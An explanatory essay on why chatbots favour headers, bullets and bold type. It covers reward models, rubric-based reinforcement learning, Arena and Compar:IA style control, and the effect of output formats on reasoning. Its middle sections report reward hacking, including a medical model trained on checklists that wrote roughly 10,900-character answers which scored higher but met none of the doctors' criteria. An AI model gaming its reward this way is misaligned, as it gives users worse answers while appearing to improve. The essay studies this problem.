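None of the online runs used an unbiased reward model, so the table can't show how much of the increase came from the planted pairs. Two earlier models, which other researchers trained from the same SFT version with ordinary reward models, suggest that heavy formatting can develop without planted pairs. The one trained with iterative DPO used bold type in 41.5% of its answers, more than any of the deliberately biased runs. The one trained with PPO used bold type in 7.85% of its answers but lists in 57.4%.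 The same starting model can therefore end up with quite different formatting habits depending on the training recipe, and commercial chatbots differ in a similar way.

### Why layout changes faster than content

The same experiment allows a rough comparison of how much training changed the model's formatting and its accuracy. Iterative DPO raised the bold rate about seventyfold, while accuracy went from 76.9% to 80.5% on a set of school maths problems, from 30.0% to 30.7% on harder maths, and from 63.4% to 62.8% on a programming test. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the training wasn't aimed at maths or code. The model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 10.2% to 33.1%, and better content may account for part of that. But adjusting for length doesn't remove any credit the GPT-4 judge gives for bold type.

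Zhang and colleagues argue that a model can raise its reward more easily through format than through better content. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does some of the time. Llama 3 can put bullets in an answer to almost any question, whether or not it knows the answer, but it may not produce a correct proof even once in a hundred attempts. Formatting also uses the same few characters everywhere, so thousands of prompts can all reinforce starting a line with a hyphen, whereas learning the date of one battle doesn't help the model answer a question about another.

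In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao and Pehlevan (2025) saw a similar narrowing in mathematical reasoning. They trained models from scratch on known mixtures of text and then applied reinforcement learning. The models consistently converged on one dominant kind of output, amplifying patterns from pretraining. Models of different sizes converged on different kinds, even when trained on the same mixture. If layout behaves the same way, this would help explain why each chatbot is so consistent while chatbots from different companies differ in their use of headers.

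### Why lists reach questions that don't need them

Optimisation amplifies whatever the reward model favours for a particular question, whether that is a list or prose. In experiments on flattery, Shapira and colleagues found that public reward models scored agreeing with a user's mistake above correcting it on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Best-of-n sampling made the chatbot agree more often on those prompts and less often on the others. A reward model that favoured lists only for questions that suit them would therefore produce a chatbot that rarely used lists for other questions.

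The problem starts when the reward model applies one average bonus for lists to every question. Suppose half the preference data consists of how-to questions, where lists win 80% of the time, and the other half consists of personal questions, where they win only 40%. Lists then win 60% of the time overall, so a reward model that can't distinguish the two kinds of question gives them a bonus of 0.41. If 40% of answers start out as lists and η = 0.1, optimisation raises that rate to 97% or 98% for both kinds. With a separate score for each kind, the same annotator votes would reduce lists to about 1% of answers to personal questions.

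Real reward models and AI judges are probably somewhere in between. Soumik's judges favoured markdown much less for creative writing than for factual questions, and different chatbots largely use lists for the same questions, so the reward models and judges do distinguish between prompts to some extent.

Preference data can also place almost no constraint on the score a reward model gives a layout. Wang, Shi and colleagues point out in *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the Bradley-Terry loss only compares answers to the same prompt, so it does not penalize a reward model for adding 10 to the score of every answer to one prompt. But the reward model reads the prompt and the answer together, so it may attach the extra points to whatever the answers to that prompt have in common, such as their format. They call this prompt-template bias.

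Suppose both responses in every training comparison are the type of text the prompt asked for, such as two technical articles or two advertisements. Then no comparison marks an article as the wrong response to a request for an advertisement. If the reward model has learned to give articles higher scores, it may score an article above a real advertisement even when the prompt asks for an advertisement. When the chatbot happens to write an article for such a prompt during reinforcement learning, the high score would teach it to write articles regardless of the request.

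To test this, Wang and colleagues built a dataset of 50,000 prompts and responses in 20 required formats and trained a reward model on it. They then had GPT-4 answer a request for an advertising phrase about healthy eating in five different formats. The reward model scored a technical article highest, at −3.01, just ahead of the actual advertisement at −3.15. A diary-like record and a poem scored far lower, at −7.88 and −8.50.

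The gap of 0.14 between the top two is equivalent to a 53% preference, but optimisation can magnify a lead that small. The evidence for the mechanism is otherwise thin, consisting largely of selected examples from a dataset designed to expose the problem. In another of these examples, a request for a journal entry about the night sky, the same reward model ranked the technical article last. The formats were also genres of writing rather than headers and bullets. The argument could still apply to layout. If both answers to most how-to questions have lists, the reward model can't learn from those comparisons how much to reward a list elsewhere.

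### Longer answers and training on checklists

Researchers studied the growth of answer length before studying layout. According to Wang and colleagues, Singhal and colleagues showed in 2023 that raters favoured longer, more detailed-looking answers even when they were no better, and that reward models could use length as a shortcut. Newer methods haven't removed the problem.

One of them replaces the single overall score with a rubric, a checklist written for each prompt. An AI judge marks which items an answer satisfies, and the reward is usually the weighted share of items it satisfies. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B this way on medical and science questions, and its answers became longer and contained more claims. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that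 judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the original on 78.4%.

About 90% of the weight in those rubrics went to items graded on whether an answer mentions something, such as a particular fact about pregnancy. A longer answer can mention more of these things, and a stock line about consulting a doctor can satisfy a safety item. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the trained model gained mostly on items that reward mentions and lost on accuracy, relevance and conciseness, though they describe the link between these items and the longer answers as correlational. A checklist of separate points also seems likely to encourage answers made of separate points, but the study didn't test this because it measured only length.

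*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examines why a checklist has this effect. When the reward is a weighted sum of checklist items, an easy item can add as much as a hard one. A reminder to drink water counts as much as the correct decision about whether a patient needs emergency care, and the model can produce the reminder far more reliably. The researchers checked this before any training by editing answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

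Training had the effects expected from those numbers. Qwen3 4B's answers became four times as long, and its score on detailed medical checklists rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on criteria that doctors wrote and the researchers kept out of training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with about 10,900 characters and met neither of the doctors' two criteria, one of which was that the referral not be buried in text. These runs used no KL penalty by default, and increasing it restored the lost quality only at the point where the model stopped learning.

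The damage depended on the subject. Two AI judges that saw no checklist preferred the untrained model's medical answers, but both preferred the trained model in dialogue and writing. Shortening the medical answers by 42% did not change their score on the doctors' criteria, so length itself was not the main cause. Grouping the same checklist items so that an answer had to satisfy a whole group at once recovered about a third of the loss.

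## What do rankings that adjust for style show?

Developers also have a commercial reason to want answers that win comparisons, because public chatbot rankings are based on those comparisons. When a ranking adjusts for style, how far models move gives a rough idea of how much layout affects votes.

### From blind votes to a score

On Arena, the best known of these rankings, users vote without knowing which models wrote the two answers. According to Arena (2026), its text leaderboard covered 427 models and about 9.2 million votes on 22 November. Because some models face stronger opponents than others, Arena ranks them with the Bradley-Terry formula rather than by simple win rate. Reward models use the same formula to score individual answers, but Arena uses it to give each chatbot one strength, β. Arena finds the strengths that best fit all the votes and rescales them for display. On the usual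 scale, a model rated 400 points above another has ten-to-one odds of beating it.

The gaps near the top are far smaller than that. In November, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points and the tenth model had 1,501. On the usual scale, the leader would beat the tenth model only about 54% of the time, so even a slight preference for one layout could reorder the top ten. Arena now shows a range of possible ranks next to each model's rank, but that range reflects only random error in the votes.

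### Adding style to the formula

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control in August 2024. LMSYS, the research group that ran Arena at the time, wanted to know why the small GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Claude so low. It added four features of the answers to the formula, namely length in tokens and the numbers of headers, list elements and bold phrases:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

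Each z describes how the two answers differ in one feature. LMSYS divided the difference by the sum, (A − B) / (A + B), and rescaled the result so that a z of 1 is one standard deviation. Dividing by the sum makes the gap between 20 and 40 tokens large and the gap between 500 and 520 small. Each γ is the weight of one feature, and the software fits the weights and the models' strengths together. Because every model has its own strength, the weights mostly reflect whether a given model does better when its answer is longer or more formatted than the other answer.

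| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | | | |

Take a hypothetical battle. Model A answers in 600 tokens with two headers, nine list items and six bold phrases. Model B answers in 300 tokens with no headers, three list items and two bold phrases. The relative differences are 0.33 for length, 1 for headers, and 0.5 each for lists and bold. If the standard deviation were 0.33 for length and 0.5 for the other features, the z values would be 1, 2, 1 and 1. The style terms then add up to

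0.249 × 1 + 0.024 × 2 + 0.031 × 1 + 0.019 × 1 = 0.347.

If the two models are equally strong, A should win σ(0.347), or about 59%, of such battles. Nearly three-quarters of that advantage comes from length. If the answers were equally long, A's formatting would raise its chance of winning to only 52%.

Now suppose A wins 60% of its battles with B, and this difference in style appears in every battle. The plain formula puts A about 70 points ahead. Style control attributes most of that lead to length and formatting, and leaves A 10 points ahead.

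In the 2024 rankings, adjusting for style lowered GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th, while ChatGPT-4o stayed first. LMSYS concluded that length was the dominant factor and that markdown had a secondary effect.

The table shows that the effects of length and formatting are hard to separate. The weight for lists is 0.111 when the formula includes only formatting, but 0.031 when it also includes length, so most of the apparent reward for lists was associated with longer answers. Average weights can also hide the effect on an unusual model. Claude 3 Opus moved up two places after adjusting for length alone, but eight after adjusting for formatting alone. Its answers probably had less formatting than is typical for their length, which is consistent with the sparse formatting that Sun and colleagues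 found in Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

#### Adjusting for tone

In April 2025, the team tested whether tone mattered too. Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, had Gemini 2.0 Flash label the tone of each chatbot's answers on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive, then added the labels and a count of emoji to the formula. The earlier weights barely changed:

| Feature | Weight |
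|---|---|
| Length | 0.2381 |
| Headers | 0.0290 |
| Lists | 0.0201 |
| Bold | 0.0135 |
| Emoji | −0.0039 |
| Very positive tone | 0.0285 |
| Positive tone | 0.0146 |
| Neutral tone | −0.0258 |
| Negative tone | −0.0428 |
| Very negative tone | −0.0034 |

A very positive tone had about the same weight as headers, and emoji had almost none. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. The weight for a very positive tone was higher, at 0.0419, when the formula left out length and formatting, so part of the apparent preference for enthusiasm is a preference for the length and formatting that tend to come with it. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, perhaps because some users had asked the chatbot to make fun of them.

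When the ranking adjusted for both style and tone, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell, and Claude 3.7 rose.

#### Arena's present practice

Arena still publishes style-controlled rankings, and its chat leaderboard probably shows them by default. The *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 Arena made plain Bradley-Terry, without style control, the default for its search leaderboard because style affected votes on search answers differently. That exception would make little sense if the plain version were already the default for chat. The forum thread *Text style control is out of sync* offers another hint. A user noticed that a model in the website's top ten was missing from Arena's published data, and a maintainer updated the data by hand.

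The same method can also correct for biases unrelated to style. In 2026, Arena began turning some ordinary chats into battles partway through. It found that voters in those battles favoured the answer on the left, and also favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Since May 2026, the formula has included a term for each bias.

### The incentive to tune for votes

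The experimental Maverick is the best-documented case of a company adapting a model to voters. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it entered this version on the leaderboard but published a different one for general use. LMArena, as Arena was then called, said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena released more than 2,000 of the model's battles, added the public version to the site and tightened its rules.

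Meta's customisation worked on voters. LMArena's documentation for its ranking software includes an example ranking that uses votes released in July 2025 and does not adjust for style. The experimental model is still in the top ten, just behind Grok 3 and ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Companies can also test several versions of a model and keep the one voters like best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined data on 2 million battles and 243 models. Singh, Nan and colleagues counted 27 unreleased models from Meta and 10 from Google on the main text arena between January and March 2025. Companies didn't have to publish the scores of the versions they dropped.

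Choosing the highest of several versions' scores inflates the result, even if the versions are identical, because every score contains some random error. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues entered the same small model twice under different names, and it scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. They then entered two different release candidates of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models in between. The paper's simulation of the effect is harder to use because one passage gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, while another gives about 50 points from testing 20.

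The advantage in the first experiment is pure luck, and new votes would remove it. The advantage in the second could include a real difference in how much voters like each version, which would remain however many new votes were collected. If it does, picking the winner works like best-of-n sampling, except that the company selects a whole model instead of an answer. If formatting wins votes, the selected model will tend to format more, even if nobody at the company looked at how its answers were laid out.

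Training on Arena's data also helps models do better on Arena-style prompts. Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a fine-tuning mixture from 0% to 70% while keeping the mixture the same size. The win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from such prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Some of that gain could come from familiarity with the topics users ask about rather than from style. Access to the data was uneven. Google received an estimated 19.2% of it and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7%.

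Singh and several co-authors work for Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena. They disclose this and say they began the study after noticing that one of their models appeared in fewer battles than commercial rivals. Their experiments with their own models don't depend on their view of the competition, but their employer's interest could have biased their account of who received special treatment.

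Meta entered a model customised for human preference and tested many versions, and the experimental Maverick fell in the ranking once the formula included style and tone. None of this is direct evidence that companies added headers and bullets to win votes. Meta has not published what it changed, and the adjustment for Maverick included length and enthusiasm as well as formatting. The link to layout comes from Willison, an informed observer, whose opinion is that bulleted lists and answers of a certain length tend to do better on the leaderboard.

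Arena has since closed some of these gaps. Its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the policy in force since April 2026, requires a company that lists a model before release to confirm that the public version will be identical. If the company tested the model anonymously, the model's score stays marked as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version, which should remove the advantage from luck. Companies may still test several versions in private, and Arena gives them conversation data from those tests. Style control doesn't change that data, so a company that trains on voters' choices can still learn which layouts they prefer.

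### What won votes in France

The most detailed analysis of layout and votes is *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026). It covers 137,113 French-language battles between 116 models on Compar:IA, leaving out ties. The French government opened this arena in October 2024, and Zilinskas works for it. The study measured only the text on the screen when the user voted, since about 11% of the conversations continued afterwards.

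They fitted the formula first with one formatting feature at a time, then with all five together, and finally with all five plus length, readability, vocabulary and sentence structure. The table shows the change in the odds of winning for a difference of one standard deviation.

| Feature | Alone | With other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
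| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% |

Percentage increases in odds can make an effect sound larger than it is. If two models are equally strong, raising one model's odds of winning by 19% raises its win rate from 50% to 54%, and raising its odds by 11% raises its win rate to 53%.

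Bold was the most reliable formatting feature. The effect of lists almost disappeared in the last column, because answers with many lists also tend to be long and to contain bold type. Voters may still care about lists. Qiu and colleagues found that different chatbots largely use lists for the same questions, so battles may offer few clean contrasts between an answer with a list and one without.

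Length added 8.3% to the odds in the full formula. Vocabulary variety, measured as the share of different words in each stretch of 50, added 16.8%, more than any kind of formatting. It remained a strong predictor when Zilinskas and colleagues removed common function words or, to roughly exclude names, capitalised words. It could still reflect how specific an answer is, since technical terms also raise the measure.

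Much of the raw association between bold type and winning comes from differences between models. When the formula left out a separate strength for each model, one standard deviation more bold type went with 29.1% higher odds of winning, compared with 11.0% in the full formula. Models that win more often also tend to use more bold type, which may help them win or may just be a habit that good models happen to have.

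#### Changes in rank

Adjusting for formatting alone dropped Mistral Large from 3rd to 24th and raised GPT-5.3 from 45th to 27th. The full formula moved 36 of the 116 models at least ten places. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places, and GPT-5.3 rose 43.

Yet the extra features hardly helped to predict the votes. The formula with formatting predicted the winner correctly in 63.5% of battles, and adding length and language raised that to 64.2%. Because the scores are so close together, a small change in a model's score can still move it past dozens of others without much effect on the expected result of any one battle.

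#### Topics, tasks and longer conversations

More bold type was associated with more wins in all 14 subjects that had enough votes to analyse. The association was strongest for politics, with 63.7% higher odds of winning, followed by law (43.9%) and health (36.0%), and weakest for education (15.0%). Subjects with fewer votes have wide margins of error, so their order may not be reliable.

Tasks differed more than subjects. Zilinskas and colleagues sorted the opening prompts by keywords:

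| Task | Bold | Headers | Lists | Code blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | +26.7%* | +7.3%* | +14.4%* | −1.0% |
| Writing | +15.1%* | +9.6%* | +3.8% | −6.1%* |
| Code | +28.1%* | +6.3% | +2.5% | +13.1%* |
| Summarisation | +34.7%* | +10.2% | +2.0% | −4.5% |
| Advice | +38.9%* | −0.7% | −1.6% | −1.5% |
| Translation | −11.8% | +3.0% | +12.1% | +23.2%* |

An asterisk marks a result whose 95% interval excludes zero. Bold type was not significantly associated with winning in translation, where there is rarely a key phrase to highlight. For advice, voters favored answers with more bold type but not those with more headers or lists. Lists were a significant advantage only in explanations. Code blocks helped in coding and hurt in writing, which explains why they seemed to make no difference on average.

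These figures are exploratory. Nobody has checked the keyword sorting on this data, about a third of the prompts fit no category, and with so many comparisons a few will look significant by chance. But the figures suggest that voters don't reward every kind of formatting on every task, and that a model that uses the same layout for every task gains little from much of its formatting.

The association also weakened in longer conversations. In the full formula, bold type raised the odds by 15.8% when the user voted after one question but by only 3.1% after two or more. For headers, the figures were 8.6% and 3.5%. The effect of varied vocabulary fell only slightly, from 16.2% to 13.7%. One possible reason is that layout matters more when voters have seen little else of a model. But users choose whether to ask a second question, and those who do may have different tasks or read differently. Only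 about one battle in nine had more than one question.

### Votes inside a chat app

Visitors to Arena and Compar:IA choose to go to a site for comparing models. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a ranking built from the votes of people using a chat app. The app is run by Scale, which supplies training data to AI developers. Registered users can talk to many models, and the app occasionally offers them a second answer from a rival of the model they are using. About 60% of these users vote in three battles or fewer. Their median age is 31, and 88.6% have been to college.

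These users also favoured longer and more formatted answers. An answer that was 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one that was 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%, with the rest being ties. Scale's formula adjusts for length, the total number of markdown elements and loading time. Adjusting for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the wordiest models, from 1st to 4th, while adjusting for markdown alone left it in 1st. The publicly released version of Llama 4 Maverick ranked last of the 13 models before any adjustment and 12th after it, although an experimental version had done well on Arena.

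Scale's findings show how easily such a formula can mislead. Users preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale suggests that they may associate a wait with careful thought, but acknowledges that an unmeasured difference could explain the preference. People probably don't enjoy waiting, and the slower answers may have had more reasoning behind them. A positive weight for bold type could likewise reflect an unmeasured difference rather than a liking for bold type.

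OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini didn't consistently use markdown through the API, and Scale showed their answers unchanged. Adjusting for markdown alone raised o3 from 9th to 5th. The adjustment partly corrected for a technical default, since the two models might have done better if Scale had asked them for markdown. A model can therefore rank lower because of a layout that users of the company's own chat site would never see.

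#### Why the weights can't be compared

The results of the three arenas shouldn't be compared directly. In Arena's 2024 formula, the weight of 0.019 for bold type amounts to about 1.9% higher odds per standard deviation, against 11.0% on Compar:IA, but this difference doesn't mean that French voters care six times as much about bold type.

The two figures use different units, because a standard deviation describes a different change in the text on each site. Arena divides the difference between two answers by their sum, so one bold phrase against none and 20 against none both count as the largest possible difference. Zilinskas and colleagues use the plain difference, so 20 against none counts 20 times as much as one against none. Scale adds all markdown elements into one number.

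The weights also depend on what else is in the formula, which is why the figures for lists shrank on both Arena and Compar:IA. The sites also differ in language, questions, models and period, so it is safer to compare the directions of the effects than their sizes. On all three sites, longer and more formatted answers tend to win. Length far outweighs formatting on Arena, but bold type has a slightly larger weight than length on Compar:IA.

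### Does the adjustment remove bias or quality?

An answer can be long because it is padded or because it covers something the other answer left out. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where working through the problem step by step makes a model's answer both longer and more likely to be right. Voters may reward the correct answer, but the formula will attribute some of the win to length, so style control would lower a model's score for reasoning well. Headers and bold type raise the same problem if they help a reader find the relevant part of a long answer.

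*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) treats length as a mediator, a step on the path from a cause to its effect. Replacing one chatbot with another changes the length of the answers, which then changes the verdict. The chatbot also affects the verdict directly, through everything else in its answers. Adjusting for length removes the effect that passes through length and keeps the direct one.

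In AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model m with a baseline model b on 805 prompts. Dubois and colleagues fitted the formula

P(m beats b) = σ(θ_m − θ_b + φ · tanh(ΔL / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · d),

where θ is a model's general strength, ΔL is the difference in length, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and d is the difficulty of the prompt. The weight φ measures the effect of length, and ψ allows some models to cope better than others with difficult prompts. The tanh function flattens out for large differences, so an enormous answer gains little over a very long one. To get the adjusted win rate, they set ΔL to zero and averaged the result over all the prompts. The result estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

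The raw win rate was easy to manipulate. The same version of GPT-4 won 22.9% of comparisons when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. The adjustment narrowed this range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. It also raised the ranking's correlation with Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although this gain could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

Arena had not yet introduced style control, so the comparison was with people's unadjusted votes. Removing GPT-4's preference for length made its ranking more like the voters' ranking. If GPT-4 had favoured length exactly as much as the voters did, the two rankings should have become less alike, so the result suggests that GPT-4 exaggerated people's milder preference for length. This is a good argument for adjusting an AI judge's rankings when the judge is meant to stand in for people.

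Compar:IA's live leaderboard adjusts for length and formatting by default. In July 2026, turning the adjustment on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. Anyone who already thought GPT-5.3 was the better model would see this change as a correction, but that belief isn't independent evidence. There is no independent standard for checking people's votes, and Zilinskas and colleagues looked for one in tests of ability.

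They therefore compared the rankings with seven benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and programming. With the broadest, the Epoch Capabilities Index, the correlation across 38 models was 0.717 for the raw ranking, 0.703 after adjusting for formatting and 0.635 with the full formula. The ranking adjusted for formatting had a slightly lower correlation than the raw one on all seven benchmarks, but none of the differences was statistically clear. The Epoch comparison didn't include GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium, so it didn't cover the largest changes in rank. The results give no reason to think that the adjusted ranking measures ability better, but they can't show that it is worse, because a benchmark of hard science questions doesn't measure how useful an answer is to someone asking about a tenancy agreement.

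Adjustment can also create new ways to cheat. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers down to a few characters and left intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. A formula without safeguards counted the losses as an effect of shortness, which raised the win rate from 3.7% to an adjusted 25.9%. A small penalty on the length weight reduced the adjusted rate to 12.2%. Style control also adjusts only for the features it counts. None of the arenas' formulas includes signposting sentences or summary lines, so a model could keep any votes those win.

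Zilinskas and colleagues recommend that arenas publish raw and adjusted rankings side by side, and treat the gap between them as a measure of how much a model's place depends on presentation. They also call for an experiment in which an arena randomly varies the formatting of answers but keeps the content the same. In 2024, LMSYS announced plans for randomised trials of length and markdown. An arena is well placed to run such a trial because it already controls how each answer appears on screen. If formatting matters mainly to voters who have little else to judge by, removing it should change more votes after a first question than later in a conversation.

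## Does the format hide or distort the model's reasoning?

Layout can help an answer win votes whether or not the answer is right, so critics' objections to the house style go beyond taste. They say that a required format makes a model reason worse, that lists drop the links between points, that polish makes wrong answers look right, and that a tidy explanation misrepresents how the model reached its answer and how sure it is. People often treat these objections as one, but the evidence for them differs a great deal.

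### Does a required format make a model reason worse?

A language model predicts each token from the ones before it, so writing out the steps of a sum before the total can help it get the total right. A format can interfere by leaving less room for the steps or by putting the answer first.

Most experiments on this question test formats much stricter than bullet points. The most common is JSON, which programs use to exchange data as labelled fields, such as one for the reason and one for the answer. Developers can ask for JSON in the prompt or enforce it with constrained decoding, in which software blocks any token that would break the format.

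In *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), Tam, Wu and colleagues tested five models and found that strict formats usually lowered their scores on reasoning tasks. On school maths problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 76.0% in ordinary text, 74.7% when the prompt asked for JSON, and 49.3% when the prompt also specified the fields. Claude 3 Haiku fell further, from 86.5% to 23.4%, but about 60% of its JSON answers had errors that stopped a program from reading them, so its score may be a poor measure of its reasoning. Gemini 1.5 Flash, however, got better at choosing a medical diagnosis from a fixed list when it had to use JSON.

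The order of the fields explains one of the worst results. When asked to join the last letters of several names, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer field before the reason field in every JSON response, so it answered before working through the problem.

Kurt blamed the prompts in *Say What You Mean*. One of the JSON prompts told the model to use "the tool" without naming a tool, mentioning JSON or listing any fields. Kurt wrote a better prompt with a worked example and reran three tasks on Llama 3 8B. Structured output then scored slightly higher on all three, including 77% against 73% on the last-letter task, a difference of only six answers out of 150. Kurt works for .txt, a company that promotes structured generation, but his objection to the prompts holds regardless.

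#### Asking for a format and enforcing it

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) separately measured the effects of asking for a format and enforcing it. They gave ten models competition maths, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles. The six open-weight models averaged 61.5% when they could answer in any format. The table shows their averages when the prompt required JSON, XML (another data notation), LaTeX (a notation for typesetting scientific papers) or markdown.

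| Format | Asked for | Asked for and enforced |
|---|---|---|
| JSON | 56.4% | 54.3% |
| XML | 57.4% | 54.5% |
| LaTeX | 56.8% | 57.0% |
| Markdown | 58.6% | 57.1% |

Most of the loss came from the request alone. Markdown caused the smallest loss, 2.9 points, but here it meant a fixed template with one header for the reasoning and another for the answer. The models could also use headers and bullets in the comparison condition, so the experiment doesn't compare the house style with plain prose.

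Three newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, gained one to three points on average from the request. Grok and GPT gained most on the logic puzzles, where the template seems to have made them apply the clues more systematically.

Researchers still disagree about whether enforcing an output format hurts performance. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) reports that asking for JSON lowered the maths test scores of six model sizes by 0.2 to 5.2 points, and attributes the drop mainly to constrained decoding, which enforces the format as the model generates text. But in *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) report that in their tests on open models, enforcing a format worked as well as or better than not enforcing it, as long as the prompt and expected format stayed the same.

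They also prove that enforcement can't hurt under certain conditions. Suppose a model's answer is a single token. The model gives the right answer a probability of 60%, wrong answers in the right format 20%, and output that breaks the format 20%. Constrained decoding removes the last group and rescales the rest, so the right answer's probability rises to 60 / 80, or 75%. For an answer of T tokens, the same thing happens at each step:

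P(right answer, enforced) = P(right answer) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

Each Z is the share of probability the model gives to permitted tokens at that step. Each Z is at most 1, so the result is never lower than the original probability.

The proof assumes that the format permits the right answer and that the reasoning before the answer stays the same. It also counts a correct answer in the wrong format as an error, which makes sense when software reads the output but not when a person reads a chat. Nguyen and colleagues accept that a constraint can help or hurt when it also applies to the reasoning.

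#### Long forms and tight limits

*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) reports the largest recent losses. Fan gave models 100 hard maths problems and a long JSON form, with fields for understanding the problem, known values, the approach, checked steps and the answer. Fan also prompted them for the same content in prose. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% either way, while Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped from 80.7% in prose to 52.5% in JSON.

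Haiku often reached its token limit before it finished, which accounts for much of its loss. GPT-4o mini scored 28 points lower than it did with a short prompt to think step by step, and a higher limit that prevented cut-off answers didn't help.

Fan concludes that formatting competes with reasoning for a model's spare capacity. But Sonnet and Haiku scored almost the same with the short prompt (89.3% and 88.7%), so the only evidence that Haiku had less spare capacity is the drop in its score that the theory is meant to explain. In Lee and colleagues' maths test, asking the same Haiku model for JSON raised its accuracy by 1.1 points. They used a much simpler template, so the template's length and the token limit probably matter more than JSON itself.

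Stronger models may lose some accuracy in JSON too. Fan also tested Claude Opus 4.7 on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, and its score fell from 96.2% to 91.0% in JSON, a difference of seven answers out of 133.

#### Reasoning before formatting

Before answering, many current chatbots write out their reasoning in a trace that users may see only in summary. The content of the answer is usually settled before the model starts writing headers and bullets.

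Lee and colleagues found that separating reasoning from formatting recovers most of the lost accuracy. Letting the open models think first improved accuracy in 43 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and reduced it in 11. Having them answer freely and then reformat the answer in a second pass improved accuracy in 42 and reduced it in only two. Less than 3% of the sentences in the traces were about format. In Fan's version of the experiment, Haiku scored 54.3% when it reasoned inside the required format and 82.0% when it reasoned first. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Constraining*, combine the two steps in one response, using a trigger to switch the model from free reasoning to a strict format.

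A study of medical images also suggests that models mainly need room to work through a problem. *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model* (2026) reports that one model became about 19 percentage points more accurate when the researchers deleted a sentence forbidding commentary, reasoning and a chosen answer. Its responses grew from 86 to 480 tokens. The researchers suspect that the ban on reasoning had lowered accuracy, but they lifted all three bans together.

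When Lee and colleagues asked five models for open-ended pieces in LaTeX, an AI judge scored the writing 5 to 16 points lower, and stripping out the markup before judging made little difference. Letting the models reason first did not close the gap and sometimes widened it. A format can therefore affect how well a model writes even if the model has already worked out the content.

The closest evidence on the house style comes from Nemotron 3 Nano, one of the open models in Lee and colleagues' study. When free to choose its layout for logic puzzles, it often began with a markdown table and filled it in before working through the clues. Early mistakes then spread to the rest of the answer. The JSON template made it reason first, and its accuracy rose. A chatbot that opens its answer with a bold verdict could have the same problem, unless it has already reached that verdict in a reasoning trace.

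### What a list can leave out

Even a well-reasoned answer may not show its reasoning to the reader. Suppose someone asks whether to replace an old water heater now or wait until it breaks. A prose answer might say:

> It's better to replace it this summer unless you expect to move before winter, because it will probably fail within two winters and an emergency replacement costs about $600 more. Waiting would save you about $200 in interest, but that doesn't make up for the risk.

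In house style, the same answer could become:

> **Replace the water heater this summer**
>
> - **Age:** It will probably fail within two winters.
> - **Emergency costs:** An emergency replacement costs about $600 more.
> - **Interest:** Waiting would save about $200.
> - **Moving plans:** Consider whether you expect to move before winter.

The bullets keep every figure but omit the reasoning that connects them to the advice. In the prose version, "because" introduces the reasons for the advice, and "but" marks the $200 as a reason against it that the writer considered too small to change the conclusion. A reader can check that judgement, since the expected extra cost of waiting is $600 times the chance of a failure, which exceeds $200 if that chance is above one in three. "Probably" means a chance above one in two, so the advice follows.

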